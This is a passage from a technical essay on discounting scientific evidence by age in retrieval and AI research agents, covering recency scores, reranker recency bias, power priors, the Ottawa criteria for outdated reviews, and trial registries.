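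A retrieval system can instead record which facts have replaced others. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied an assistant's memory of personal facts, such as the time of a meeting. When the system ranked facts with a bonus for recency, 70 percent of its prompts still contained an outdated value. When it linked each new value to the one it replaced and retrieved only the current value, none of 1,200 prompts did. But in more realistic conversations, language models correctly linked at most 6 percent of updates to the facts they replaced.

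### Tests on scientific papers

None of these systems was tested on scientific papers. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, describe a system they entered in a competition on searching scientific papers as the collection grows. It first classifies the question. For questions about current developments, it gives more weight to recency. For surveys and foundational questions, it gives more weight to a term that rises with age:

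foundation = 1 − exp(−age/h)

Adding time-based terms to a full-text search raised its NDCG from 0.275 to 0.285 in the first three-month period, and from 0.153 to 0.180 in the last. The relevance ratings came from users' clicks, so part of the gain may reflect users' preference for newer papers. Wu and Yang didn't measure how much the recency and foundation terms each contributed, or test whether the gains were statistically significant.

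A version that Wu and Yang tried during development did far worse. Adding time cut the NDCG of the same kind of search from 0.330 to 0.009. The top 1,000 results still contained 92 percent of the relevant papers, but hardly any remained in the top ten. Wu and Yang suspect they scaled or weighted the scores badly. An agent that opens only the first few results would have found almost nothing useful, so anyone who adds a decay score should compare the results with and without it.

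Wu and Yang's formula can also mislead anyone who copies its settings. They call h a half-life, but exp(−age/h) falls to 37 percent at age h. If h is five years, the actual half-life is about 3.5 years.

Favoring newer studies seemed to help with health questions. *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) searched 20.6 million PubMed abstracts to answer questions from three datasets. It reports that retrieving fewer documents and favoring recent, highly cited ones improved F1 by up to 10 percent.

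The best cut-off year can depend on the measure. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) gives results for a health question task with different cut-offs. F1 was 58.7 with papers from 2020 onward and 50.0 with papers from 1980 onward. But precision, the share of the system's answers that were correct, was highest with papers from 2005 onward, at 68.1, compared with 59.7 with papers from 2020 onward.

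Age can also count for less, almost as a tie-breaker. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave each PubMed article one to seven points for its type of study and up to one more for being recent, so a new but weak type of study can't overtake a much stronger one on date alone. Removing the whole reliability check, which also included a language model's judgment of the methods, lowered the best accuracy on medical exam questions from 44 to 40 percent. The researchers didn't measure the effect of date separately.

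### Recency bias in language models that rank documents

Many systems use a language model to rank the retrieved passages by relevance. The model may favor newer passages even if the system has no decay score. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* with seven models, including GPT-4o and open models from Meta and Alibaba.

Each model first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added invented publication dates, giving the lowest-ranked passage the date 1 January 2025 and making each passage above it a year older, so the top one appeared to date from 1926. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.78 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

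The researchers also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They added the date 1980 to the passage a model had preferred and 2025 to the other. On average, the models switched their preference in 9 to 25 percent of pairs.

The ranking figures probably overstate the bias. The top passages had the oldest dates, so almost any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Replacing the passage at rank 5 with the one at rank 53 would move the top ten's average date forward by 4.8 years. The models sorted the list in overlapping groups of ten, so a second pass could have moved passages even without dates. Fang and colleagues don't report such a pass, which would have shown how much movement to expect. Random reshuffling would also produce the pattern they found, in which the top of the list became newer and the bottom older.

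All seven models date from 2023 or 2024. The larger ones were generally more stable, so current models may be less affected, but only a new test could show this. Fang and colleagues call for ways to reduce the bias but don't test any. A simple precaution is to hide the dates while a model judges relevance, then consider age separately.

Commercial AI search engines also tend to cite recent pages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that citations fall exponentially with a page's age. Age had almost no relation to a page's position within an answer, so the pattern arises earlier, when the systems retrieve pages and choose which to cite. Doubao and DeepSeek leaned most strongly toward recent pages, while Yuanbao cited the oldest. These results don't prove a bias, because the web may contain more new pages on the topics people ask about, just as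 growth in the number of published papers distorts citation half-lives.

### Cut-offs and misleading dates

A strict date limit can remove the study that settled a question. In 2005, Ioannidis cited the large trial of hormone treatment, so a search limited to the last ten years would miss it. The same search could still return a recent article that repeats the claim the trial contradicted.

A decay score with a threshold has the same effect. With a half-life of five years and a threshold of 0.1, *Chronofy*'s formula would discard everything more than about 17 years old, however reliable the source. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) describes a way to avoid this in medical searches. When the results span more than 20 publication years, the system samples years about three years apart and ranks the papers within each year by citations. An old landmark study is then ranked only against papers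 from the same year. This keeps a range of dates in the results, although the most cited paper in a year may still be wrong.

Even a well-chosen half-life can give the wrong ranking if the system measures age from the wrong date. The 2025 review discussed earlier ended its search eleven months before the 2023 review did. If the two were equally similar to the question, a system scoring them in December 2026 with an α of 0.7 and a half-life of five years would put the 2025 review ahead by about 0.05 if it used publication dates, but the 2023 review ahead by about 0.02 if it used search dates.

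Databases often store several dates for a paper, and it's possible that none of them is the evidence date. Wu and Yang used the publication date because the fields for creation and updates were often empty or didn't fit the period they were studying. Sun and colleagues base their date score on both the article's own date and the date PubMed last revised its record, so a change to the indexing of a 1998 trial could make the trial look new.

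Reprints and minor edits cause the same problem. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo, but still reset the displayed date. Karhade's system would make this worse if an agent applied it unchanged to literature, because it resets a value's age whenever the value is repeated. Resetting the age makes sense for a second blood pressure reading, but a reprinted textbook repeats a claim without testing it. An agent should reset a claim's age only when someone has checked the claim against new evidence, and should give a copied passage the date of its earliest known version.

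## When age should lower the weight of evidence

An agent that has the right date for every source still has to decide how much those dates should matter. A decay score combines two separate questions into one number: how strong the study was as evidence, and whether its conclusion still applies to the patients, treatments or systems in the user's question.

A 1995 trial that randomly assigned 5,000 patients is as strong today as it was then, unless someone has found an error in it. But its conclusion may no longer apply if nearly all patients now take another drug that prevents the same disease. Age mainly affects whether a conclusion still applies, and is at best an indirect sign of how strong the evidence is. For example, fewer researchers registered their trial plans in advance twenty years ago, but an agent can check whether a particular trial was registered in advance.

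In the *Guidance Recap Podcast* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the statistician James Travis lists the quality and the relevance of older data as separate factors in the agency's January 2026 draft guidance on trials that combine new data with older data. Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026), a summary of the guidance, places recency under relevance, along with the patient population, the outcomes measured and changes in standard care. Travis also advises researchers to start from all the relevant evidence and to keep results that cast doubt on a treatment. A strict age limit could remove those results.

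### What an empty search is worth

An agent can often check whether a claim still stands by searching for a successor, meaning later evidence or guidance that supersedes it. Suppose that of 100 claims of the same age, 50 still stand and 50 have a successor. If the agent finds 80 percent of the successors, it will find 40 and miss 10. Of the 60 claims for which it finds no successor, 50 (83 percent) still stand.

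In general, if S is the share of claims that survive to a given age and r is the chance that the search would find a successor if one existed, then after an empty search:

chance that the claim still stands = S / (S + (1 − S)(1 − r))

This is Bayes' theorem, with the assumption that the search never mistakes an unrelated paper for a successor.

| Share surviving to this age (S) | Before searching | Empty search, r = 0.3 | Empty search, r = 0.8 | Empty search, r = 0.95 |
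|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 36% | 69% |

An agent usually gains more from a better search than from a better estimate of the half-life. The half-lives for changed Cochrane conclusions ranged from 29 to 73 years, which puts the chance that a 20-year-old conclusion still stands between 62 and 83 percent. If a search with an 80 percent chance of finding a reversal (r = 0.8) finds none, the range narrows to between 89 and 96 percent. With an r of 0.95, it is 97 to 99 percent, so the choice of half-life hardly matters.

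The survival estimate, S, still helps an agent decide which claims to check. A search adds little when S is already 0.98, so the agent should start with claims that matter to the answer and have a low S. Repeating a search helps only if the new search can find papers the last one missed. Two independent searches that each find 80 percent of successors (r = 0.8) would together find 96 percent, but two similar queries to the same database would mostly miss the same papers.

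The formula estimates whether a claim has a successor, but a claim may lack one only because nobody has tested it. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for later studies that tested the results of 89 clinical studies, each with more than 2,000 citations. Only 24 had a later study that was comparable and at least as strong. Earlier research that they cite found no such test for 48 percent of highly cited psychiatry studies and 58 percent of critical care studies. An agent should therefore distinguish a claim that a later trial confirmed from one for which it found no later trial.

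### When searches miss successors

A search is likely to miss a successor if the newer paper uses different terms, if a database has not yet indexed it, or if the agent opens only the first few results. Two trained researchers on da Costa's team independently searched PubMed for the best later test of each study, and they initially chose the same paper only 36 percent of the time. Their agreement rose to 91 percent once both could see the two candidates, so they had disagreed mainly because their searches found different papers. This suggests that one search is often not enough to find the best evidence, although 36 percent is not an estimate of r, because two different papers can both be valid successors.

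Some successors never appear in a journal. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles…* covers 187 meta-analyses with 1,617 studies. Of these studies, 373 (23 percent) were unpublished or appeared only in sources such as conference abstracts and reports, and their effect on the meta-analyses was unclear. If 23 percent of successors were also unavailable to a search, one that found 90 percent of the rest would have an r of only 0.69. Finding nothing would then raise a 50 percent chance that no successor exists to 76 percent, instead of 91 percent. But the 373 studies included only 14 percent of the participants, so the missing successors may tend to be small.

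### How old evidence stops applying

The best reason to discount old evidence is that the things it describes change over time. According to *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, the main concern about reusing control patients from earlier trials is that they may differ from current patients, for example because supportive care has improved. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* also lists differences in diagnostic criteria and disease stage. If a new scanner detects milder cases, patients with the same diagnosis will do better on average than before, even if treatment has not changed.

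Drift affects some numbers more than others. Suppose an old trial found that a drug cut deaths by a quarter, from 20 percent of patients to 15 percent. Better hospital care has since lowered the death rate without the drug to 10 percent. If the drug still cuts deaths by a quarter, it now saves 2.5 patients in 100 instead of five. The trial's relative effect is still right, but its absolute benefit is twice the current one. An agent that needs the absolute benefit should apply the old relative effect to a recent death rate without the drug.

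A comparator can also go out of date. A trial that compared a drug with the standard treatment of 1998 can't show whether the drug works better than today's.

The reported effect of a drug can change even if its real effect doesn't. In *The fading of reported effectiveness*, Gehr, Weiss and Porzsolt (2006) assume that a treatment's real effect is constant and attribute changes in the reported effect to changes in bias. *A meta-epidemiological study on the reported treatment effect of pregabalin* found that the reported benefit of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, fell by about 0.4 points every five years, and still by 0.3 points after adjusting for trial size, trial length and type of pain.

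The pregabalin result gives some support to an age discount, because features that an agent could easily check explain only a small part of the decline. But *Treatment Success in Cancer* found that the average advantage of new treatments shrank over time in trials by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, while trials by a publicly funded Canadian group showed no significant trend. Those trials also tested different treatments, so the company's later drugs may have offered less improvement over better standard care, which would not make its earlier results wrong.

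### The power prior

Statisticians can give old data less weight without discarding it by using a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. The method takes the likelihood of the historical data, which measures how well each possible effect size fits that data, and raises it to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the current data. An α of 0 ignores the old data, while an α of 1 gives it full weight, which *From priors to performance* (2026) describes as equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating.

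When the uncertainty in an estimate follows a normal distribution, the power prior divides the old study's precision by 1/α, as if the study had enrolled only α times as many patients. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, use two trials of antibiotics for diarrhea caused by the bacterium *C. difficile*. In the older trial, 71 percent of patients recovered with fidaxomicin and 61 percent with vancomycin, a ratio of 1.17. The newer trial gave a ratio of 1.16. On a logarithmic scale, the two estimates are 0.16 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.06. Combining them gives:

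estimate = (0.15 + α × 0.16) / (1 + α)

standard error = 0.06 / √(1 + α)

| Weight on the older trial (α) | Combined ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.03 to 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.06 to 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.27 |

Because the trials agree, α mainly affects the width of the interval. If the older trial had found a ratio of 1.49, the combined ratio would be 1.26 with an α of 0.5 and 1.32 with an α of 1. The discount therefore matters most when old and new results conflict, and an agent that discounts the old result then should explain why.

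### Choosing the discount

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the value of α that best predicts the current data:

α = d / (2 × N × D + d)

Here N is the number of historical observations, and d is the number of quantities to estimate. D measures how much the process that produced the old data differs from the current one, and is zero if the two are the same. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 patients from the old data when the current recovery rate is 50 percent.

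| Old recovery rate | Best α | Number of current patients the old data is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 45% | 0.091 | 91 |
| 40% | 0.024 | 24 |
| 30% | 0.006 | 6 |

The formula doesn't include a study's age. A forty-year-old study deserves full weight if nothing relevant has changed, while a two-year-old study may deserve almost none if a new treatment has changed the recovery rate. If the old recovery rate was 40 percent, the old data could never be worth more than about 25 current patients, however many patients the study included.

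Reznik also shows that using a whole data set at reduced weight gives better predictions than using part of it at full weight. This is another argument against strict cut-off dates, which keep some studies at full weight and discard the rest.

D is hard to estimate because it depends on the current rate, which the researcher is trying to find. Reznik suggests estimating D from how much several older studies differ from one another. A rough estimate is enough because using twice the best α reduces accuracy only slightly. One old study and one new one are not enough. Pawel and colleagues estimated α from the data of the two antibiotic trials, starting with every value equally likely. Although the trials agreed almost perfectly, the result barely favored high values of α. An agent with only two studies should therefore set the discount from outside knowledge of what has changed between them.

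Age enters the calculation if the effect keeps drifting. Suppose that a treatment's effect changes by small random steps, so that the variance of the total change grows by τ² each year. If v is the variance of an old trial's estimate (its standard error squared), then after t years the estimate has a variance of v + τ²t as a guide to the current effect. This is the same as using a power prior with:

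α = v / (v + τ²t)

If τ is 0.02, a trial with a standard error of 0.06, like the antibiotic trials, would have an α of 0.47 after ten years of drift. A much smaller trial with a standard error of 0.20 would have an α of 0.91. The large trial would still get about six times as much weight as the small one, but it would lose a larger share of its original weight because drift increases its uncertainty by a larger proportion. A decay score with a half-life of five years would instead cut the weight of both trials to 25 percent.

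### Why age alone is a poor reason to discount

An ordinary meta-analysis weights trials by their precision and ignores their dates. When the trials differ by more than chance would explain, a random-effects meta-analysis makes the weights more equal because it assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, but it still doesn't assume that the older trials are wrong.

A rule that used only recent trials would leave many medical questions with no evidence. *The use of older studies in meta-analyses of medical interventions* (Patsopoulos and Ioannidis, 2009) examined 157 Cochrane meta-analyses available in 2005. Forty-seven of them (30 percent) contained no trial from the previous ten years. Half of these reviews were based on searches for new trials done in 2003 or later, so out-of-date reviews were not the main reason.

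Another 89 meta-analyses contained both older and newer trials. Removing the older trials changed the statistical significance of 16 results, and the odds ratio in those 16 shifted by a median of 23 percent. Nine results lost significance, which may only be because there was less data. Seven gained significance, even though less data usually makes it harder to reach, so the older trials in those cases probably showed weaker effects or conflicted with the newer ones. Older trials did not consistently make treatments look better.

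Patsopoulos and Ioannidis conclude that nobody should undervalue evidence just because it is old, and that the importance of age has to be judged topic by topic. For example, the trials of vitamin E for premature babies dated from 1991 to 2002, when the care of such babies advanced in many ways, and the reviewers advised caution. On other topics, a good old trial may have settled the question, and repeating it could be unethical. The lack of newer trials would then reflect confidence in the old result. Only 12 of the 157 reviews discussed the age of their trials, so an agent usually has to make this judgment itself.

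A claim's age can also count in its favor, but only if researchers have tested the claim during that time. Suppose that a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that each serious test has a 60 percent chance of exposing it if it is false. If the claim passes three independent tests, the chance that it is true rises to 94 percent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³)).

The newest study is usually the least tested. Suppose five ten-year-old trials, each with 1,000 patients, found no benefit from a drug, and a new trial with 400 patients finds one. If each trial is weighted by its number of patients, the new trial gets 7 percent of the total weight. Discounting the trials by age with a half-life of five years raises its share to 24 percent, and a half-life of two years raises it to 72 percent. With the two-year half-life, one small trial would outweigh five larger ones without any evidence that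 the older results had stopped applying.

An agent that reads only the new paper may not learn about the earlier trials. *Systematic reviews are rarely used to contextualise new results* combines 15 studies of how researchers discuss their findings. One of those studies covered 33 randomized trials published in five general medical journals in May 2001. None of the trial papers updated a systematic review with its new result, and only three cited a systematic review.

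### Inflated early results

Early trials of a treatment often report larger effects than later ones. Small trials produce very uncertain estimates, and the most striking results are the most likely to be published and attract attention.

Suppose a drug's true effect equals one standard error in a small trial. About 17 percent of such trials would find a statistically significant benefit, and the average effect reported in those trials would be 2.5 times the true effect. With nine times as many patients, 85 percent of trials would find a significant benefit, and those trials would overstate the true effect by an average of only 9 percent. If journals publish mostly significant results, the reported effect will shrink as trials get larger, even though the drug hasn't changed.

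*Treatment Effect in Earlier Trials of Patients With Chronic Medical Conditions* (Alahdab et al., 2018) examined 70 meta-analyses with 930 trials. In 37 percent of the meta-analyses, the largest effect or the greatest disagreement between trials occurred in the first two trials. In those cases, the early effect was on average 2.67 times the pooled effect.

Some of this is chance. These meta-analyses averaged 13 trials, and if 13 trials came in random order, the largest effect would be in one of the first two 15 percent of the time. The chance is higher for meta-analyses with fewer trials, and the study counted disagreement as well as large effects. The factor of 2.67 comes only from meta-analyses with extreme early results, so an agent should not divide every early estimate by it.

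Da Costa and colleagues found no general inflation of effects in the highly cited studies they examined. Twenty of the 24 results with a later test held up, and the original effects were on average 1.03 times the later ones, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.21. However, 17 of the later tests were meta-analyses, most of which included the original study, and this would have brought the two estimates closer together. The original studies were also very prominent and mostly large trials, so the finding may not apply to an ordinary first trial.

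Inflated results are hard to recognize in advance. Alahdab and colleagues checked trial size, funding, early stopping and many other features, and none significantly predicted an exaggerated early effect. Similarly, *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that approved, controversial and contradicted early HIV treatments had all shown effects of similar size. It also notes that effects have shrunk in fields where large trials are common, such as nitrate and magnesium treatment after a heart attack.

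Discounting evidence by age is a poor remedy for inflated estimates, which are just as wrong on the day they appear as they are twenty years later. It gives the first trial of a new drug full weight when no other trial exists to correct it, and lowers that weight only later. It also lowers the weight of a large, accurate trial from the same year. An agent should instead be cautious about any effect that rests on one or two small trials, whatever their date.

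### Three claims

Measurements of a physical constant should not lose weight because of their age. In 1926, Albert Michelson measured the speed of light as 299,796 kilometers per second, with a stated error of 4. A later experiment that he had begun, published in 1935, gave 299,774, with a stated error of 11. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so the older measurement was much closer. Weighting the two by their stated errors gives about 299,793. Also halving each measurement's weight for every five years of age would lower the result to about 299,789, more than three times as far from the accepted value. New instruments usually improve measurements, but the smaller errors already give those measurements more weight.

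The comparison of fidaxomicin with vancomycin comes from two randomized trials with 1,164 patients in total. Age doesn't weaken the trials' design or size, but the bacteria, the patients and the other treatments may have changed since 2012. Suppose that an agent searches for later evidence at the end of 2026 with an r of 0.8 and finds nothing. If conclusions have a half-life of 45 years, the claim that fidaxomicin works better has about a 95 percent chance of still being right. If the 5.5-year median for updating signals also applies to the size of the benefit, the estimated ratio has only about a 51 percent chance of needing no major revision. These percentages are rough because the half-lives come from other kinds of claims, but an agent should at least present the ratio as an estimate from 2011 and 2012.

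The comparison also leaves out newer options. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a product made from donated gut bacteria, to prevent *C. difficile* infections from recurring.

How much an agent should discount an old AI benchmark score depends on the claim it uses the score to support. GPT-5 Pro's 13 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 is still good evidence of how that model performed, but the agent should give it no weight when estimating what the best models could do in September 2026. The agent also shouldn't average it with the newer record, because the result wouldn't describe any model's performance.

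Even a good search can't make an old record safe to present as current. If such a record has a 2 percent chance of still standing, a search with an r of 0.95 that finds nothing raises that chance to just 29 percent.

### Counting age twice

An agent can penalize old evidence several times without its developers noticing. Suppose a search system multiplies each document's score by a freshness term with a half-life of five years, and the agent then uses the same half-life to weight the studies it reads. A ten-year-old study gets a factor of 0.25 at each step, for a combined factor of about 0.06, the same as with a single half-life of 2.5 years. The effect can be even larger, because a study that the search ranks too low gets no weight at all.

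A language model that favors newer passages when it ranks the results may add a third penalty to older evidence. Fang and colleagues found that the shift toward newer passages was smaller in the top 50 results, at most 1.25 years, than in the top ten, so an agent that reads more of the list may be less exposed to this bias.

An agent can also count age twice when it combines old and new data. Suppose an old study is worth 24 current patients, as in the example with an old recovery rate of 40 percent. It supplies half of the information once researchers have data on 24 new patients, and a tenth once they have data on 216. Its share shrinks without any further adjustment, and Reznik shows that reducing α as new data arrives would count this decline twice. The exception is an effect that keeps drifting, because newer data then also needs a discount as it ages.

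To avoid counting age twice, an agent should leave it out of the ranking and apply any discount only when judging whether a conclusion still applies. If the agent's estimate already includes a successor to an older study, it should discount the older study further only for a specific change, such as a new standard treatment.

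## Detecting that a claim has been superseded or retracted

A later study on the same question may confirm an older result, narrow it to certain patients or reverse it. An agent that treats the older result as outdated in all three cases will discard good evidence. Researchers who maintain systematic reviews have worked out rules for telling these cases apart. Retractions are easier to detect because journals announce them and an agent can look them up.

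### The Ottawa criteria

The best-known rules come from a group in Ottawa, which used them to estimate the 5.5-year median for updating signals. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) explains the rules in enough detail for an agent to follow.

The agent first places the old conclusion on a five-point scale: definitely effective, probably or possibly effective, uncertain, probably or possibly ineffective, and definitely ineffective. "Promising", "likely" and "may be effective" all count as "probably or possibly effective", because the choice between them is often a matter of writing style. A review that finds a trend toward benefit but says the evidence allows no definite conclusion also belongs in this category. "Uncertain" is only for reviews whose authors saw no sign either way.

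The agent then looks for four kinds of newer sources: pivotal trials, meta-analyses that include at least one new trial, clinical guidelines and recent editions of major textbooks. A trial is pivotal if it has at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier trial, or if it appeared in one of five leading general medical journals. This keeps the search short, and the guidelines and textbooks help catch important trials published in other journals. The agent places each new source on the same scale and compares it with the old conclusion.

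| Signal | What the new evidence shows | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing findings | The conclusion moves at least two positions on the scale | May invalidate the review |
| Substantial harm | The risks outweigh the benefits | May invalidate the review |
| Superior treatment | Doctors would prefer another treatment in most settings | May invalidate the review |
| Changed effectiveness | The conclusion moves one position | Major change |
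| Wider use | The treatment also works for other groups, such as children | Major change |
| Important caveat | The benefit fades, depends on how doctors give the treatment, or comes with a new but tolerable harm | Major change |
| Opposing findings from a weaker source | The conclusion moves two positions, but only in a smaller trial or a meta-analysis that disagrees about much the same evidence | Major change |

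A move from uncertain to definitely effective counts as "opposing" because it covers two positions, even though nobody has contradicted the original review. An agent should therefore report the old and new positions as well as the name of the signal. A superior treatment can also invalidate a review whose results are all still correct, because the criteria concern whether doctors should still act on the review.

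### The two numerical tests

The agent can also add the new trials to the old meta-analysis and compare the results. The numerical tests apply only to deaths and the review's primary outcomes. If the review named more than three primary outcomes, the tests cover only deaths.

One test is whether the result has gained or lost statistical significance. A change does not count if both p-values lie between 0.04 and 0.06, such as a move from 0.041 to 0.059.

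The other test asks whether the effect has changed by at least half. Suppose a review found a relative risk of death of 0.70, which means that the treatment cut the risk by 30 percent. With new trials, the relative risk is 0.90, a cut of only 10 percent:

(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33

A treatment's new relative risk reduction signals that a review needs updating if its ratio to the old one is 0.5 or less, or 1.5 or more. For example, if 20 in 100 patients would die without the treatment, and it now appears to save two of them instead of six, the relative risk has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. The ratio is about 0.33, so the review needs updating. A new relative risk between 0.55 and 0.85 would not have been a signal.

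This test is too sensitive when the original effect is tiny. A change in relative risk from 0.98 to 0.96 doubles the risk reduction from 2 to 4 percent and counts as a signal, though it could easily be due to chance. An agent should check how many patients the change would affect before it reports the signal.

Shojania and colleagues also tested whether the old and new estimates differed significantly from each other. None of their 100 reviews met that standard.

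### Surveillance by human reviewers

Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, applied the Ottawa criteria to 24 reviews from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. For each review, they repeated the original search in about ten journals, half general and half specialized. They also checked government safety alerts and asked experts whether each conclusion was still valid. They then rated each conclusion as current or as possibly, probably or definitely outdated, and gave each review a priority for updating.

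Two reviews received high priority, five medium and 17 low. Even so, 15 of the 24 had at least one conclusion that was possibly out of date or worse.

Neither the age of a review nor the number of new studies reliably predicted its priority for updating. The high-priority reviews had gone 29 and 54 months since their last search, but some low-priority reviews had gone as long as 33 months and one medium-priority review 62. A review of a procedure for irregular heartbeat had 33 new studies but a low priority, while a review of drugs to prevent breast cancer had only three and a medium priority. Many of the new studies were small and agreed with the original review, but a single large trial of prostate cancer treatment could be enough to justify an urgent update.

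Ahmadzai and colleagues cite a study of a panel's decisions about whether to update reviews of drugs. Each new trial raised the odds of an update by 6 percent, while a new drug multiplied them by 5.7, about the same effect as 30 new trials. The panel included officials who choose which drugs to pay for, so new drugs probably mattered more to them than to most readers. Still, an agent that only counts newer papers will often be wrong about which reviews have expired.

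The researchers checked ten of the reviews again about six months later. Only eight of their 265 conclusions had a different rating, and the researchers concluded that a yearly check would be more efficient.

### Checking the verdicts against full updates

*Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) tested whether surveillance verdicts are right. The test was possible because the agency had paid for full updates of nine reviews that the researchers had assessed in 2009. Two of the nine were low-priority reviews, so the test could reveal missed changes as well as false alarms. The researchers matched 127 of the 149 original conclusions to conclusions in the updates and rated how well each verdict had held up.

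| Match with the update | Rated "out of date" in 2009 | Rated "probably out of date" | Rated "possibly out of date" | Rated "still valid" | All conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 7 | 11 | 83 | 105 |
| Fair | 4 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 21 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All matches | 8 | 7 | 27 | 85 | 127 |

The match was good for 83 percent of conclusions and at least fair for 99 percent. The 99 percent figure is too generous, because the study counted "possibly out of date" as a fair match when the update added no new evidence and left the conclusion essentially unchanged. The 16 fair matches for that verdict were therefore false alarms. The stronger verdicts were much more reliable, since all 15 conclusions rated "probably out of date" or "out of date" changed at least in part.

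Surveillance had flagged 26 of the 28 conclusions that changed at least partly, so r, the chance of finding a successor, was about 0.93. That is impressive for a search of about ten journals, but experts helped, and an agent usually can't consult any. The researchers also knew their own earlier verdicts when they judged the matches.

The one poor match concerned acid reflux. Surveillance had found that drugs and surgery still seemed to relieve symptoms about equally well, but the update found that surgery relieved heartburn better. One of the studies behind the new conclusion appeared in 2009, after the surveillance search, so the surveillance verdict may have been reasonable at the time.

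The four fair matches among the conclusions rated "out of date" came from the same review. The researchers had said that a conclusion about endoscopic treatments should be deleted because the three devices had left the market. But doctors still used one of them, another later returned, and companies introduced new ones. An agent could make the same mistake by treating a product's withdrawal as permanent.

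The priority for updating the whole review was right in seven of the nine cases and one level off in the other two. Neither low-priority review had any substantive change. The researchers report a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure matches a kappa that gives half credit for verdicts one level off. Counting only exact matches would give 0.65.

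### Why statistical methods disagree

A purely statistical method would be easier to automate because it needs no experts. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews*, Pattanittum, Laopaiboon and colleagues (2012) tried five such methods on 80 Cochrane reviews about pregnancy and childbirth. They removed the last three years of trials from each review, then checked whether each method would flag the older version as out of date.

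| Method | What triggers a flag | Reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | The result becomes significant, or the risk reduction changes by half | 34 |
| Recursive cumulative meta-analysis | The relative risk itself changes by half | 7 |
| Barrowman | There are enough new participants to make a non-significant result significant | 7 |
| Sufficiency and stability | There are enough studies to outweigh any missing ones, and the estimate is still moving | 0 |
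| Simulated power | Another study would have at least an 80 percent chance of making the result significant | 0 |

The three methods that flagged any reviews agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.14). Only one review was flagged by all three.

The Ottawa and recursive methods both use a 50 percent threshold but apply it to different numbers. In the earlier example, the recursive method divides 0.90 by 0.70 and gets 1.29, which is too small a change to count as a signal. The relative risk would have to reach 1.05 before this method flagged the review, and by then the treatment would appear slightly harmful.

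The Ottawa method probably flagged so many reviews because all 80 started with a non-significant result. Many of those effects would have been close to zero, where a small shift is a large proportional change. The effect-size test produced 31 of the method's 34 flags, and the significance test produced the other three.

The Barrowman method estimates how many new participants a result would need to become significant if the effect stays the same. If a meta-analysis of 1,000 people has a z-score of 1.4, it needs about 960 more to reach 1.96, because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of participants. Only two of the seven results the method flagged became significant, presumably because the new trials in the other five found weaker effects.

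Pattanittum and colleagues measured how often the methods agreed, but not which one best predicted a changed conclusion. Their results don't justify relying on any single method, and they give an agent good reason to say which method led it to flag a claim.

### What trial registries add

A trial registry is a public database where researchers record a trial's design and progress. An agent that searches one may learn that a relevant trial has finished before any journal publishes the result.

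Surian, Bourgeois and Dunn (2021), in *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates*, tested whether software could find these trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. They took 1,089 systematic reviews and hid the most recent fifth of each review's registered trials. The software then ranked later trials from a pool of 163,501 by how closely their wording matched that of the older trials.

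For half of the reviews, a reader going down the list would have found every hidden trial within the first 99 records. For a quarter of them, the reader would have had to go through more than 491 records. In ten reviews whose trials the researchers had checked by hand, the median was 13 records. Simple word matching beat more sophisticated methods by a wide margin, so an agent could easily run such a search.

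A trial's registry record often doesn't include its results. *Does information from ClinicalTrials.gov increase transparency and reduce bias?* describes five review teams that found 173 relevant records. Only 14 percent contained results, and those results changed none of the reviews' conclusions. In *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews*, Alqaidoom, Awadh and colleagues also conclude that many registered trials have no results available, and that adding the results that are available may make little or no difference.

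A registry is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a source of evidence. Human reviewers seem to make little use of that warning. Bashir and colleagues found that Cochrane reviews with a relevant trial completed within a year of publication waited a median of 26 months for an update, compared with 32 months for the others. Only 15 reviews had such a trial, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An agent can do better by telling the user that a large trial has finished and that its results might change the answer.

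### DeepEvidence

*DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches 17 biomedical databases. A coordinating agent sends one helper to search broadly and another to follow citations from the most promising results. The system records what they find, including conflicting results, in a network of linked papers, drugs and diseases.

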